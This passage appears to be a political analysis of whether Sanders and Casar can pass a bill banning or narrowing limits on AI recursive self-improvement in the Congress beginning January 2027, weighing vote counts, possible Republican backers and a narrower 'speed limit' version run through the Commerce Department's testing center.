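Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027, either in full or narrowed to cover only RSI. A party that controls the House or the Senate can schedule hearings and votes on such a bill, but it can't make the bill law by itself. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump will be president until January 2029. If he vetoed a ban, its supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him.

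The sponsors therefore need many Republicans to back them. Casar said only that a skinny bill could "maybe" win Republican support, which suggests that no Republican had agreed to back it when he spoke. Hawley is an obvious person to ask, since he has already backed a bill, S. 2938, that treats superintelligence as a danger. But that bill would test AI systems, and a senator who wants to test them may not want to ban anything. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have worked together on the FRONTIER Act, but that doesn't mean they would support an RSI ban.

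A narrower bill would have some advantages with Republicans. It would not need a new cabinet department, because Congress could give the job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. A leading AI company might also support the bill if it took the form of a speed limit. In return, Republicans might ask for a federal law that overrides state AI laws, which some of them sought in 2025. Amodei opposes that trade and wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

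Sanders has not joined Casar in discussing a narrower measure. In early December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).
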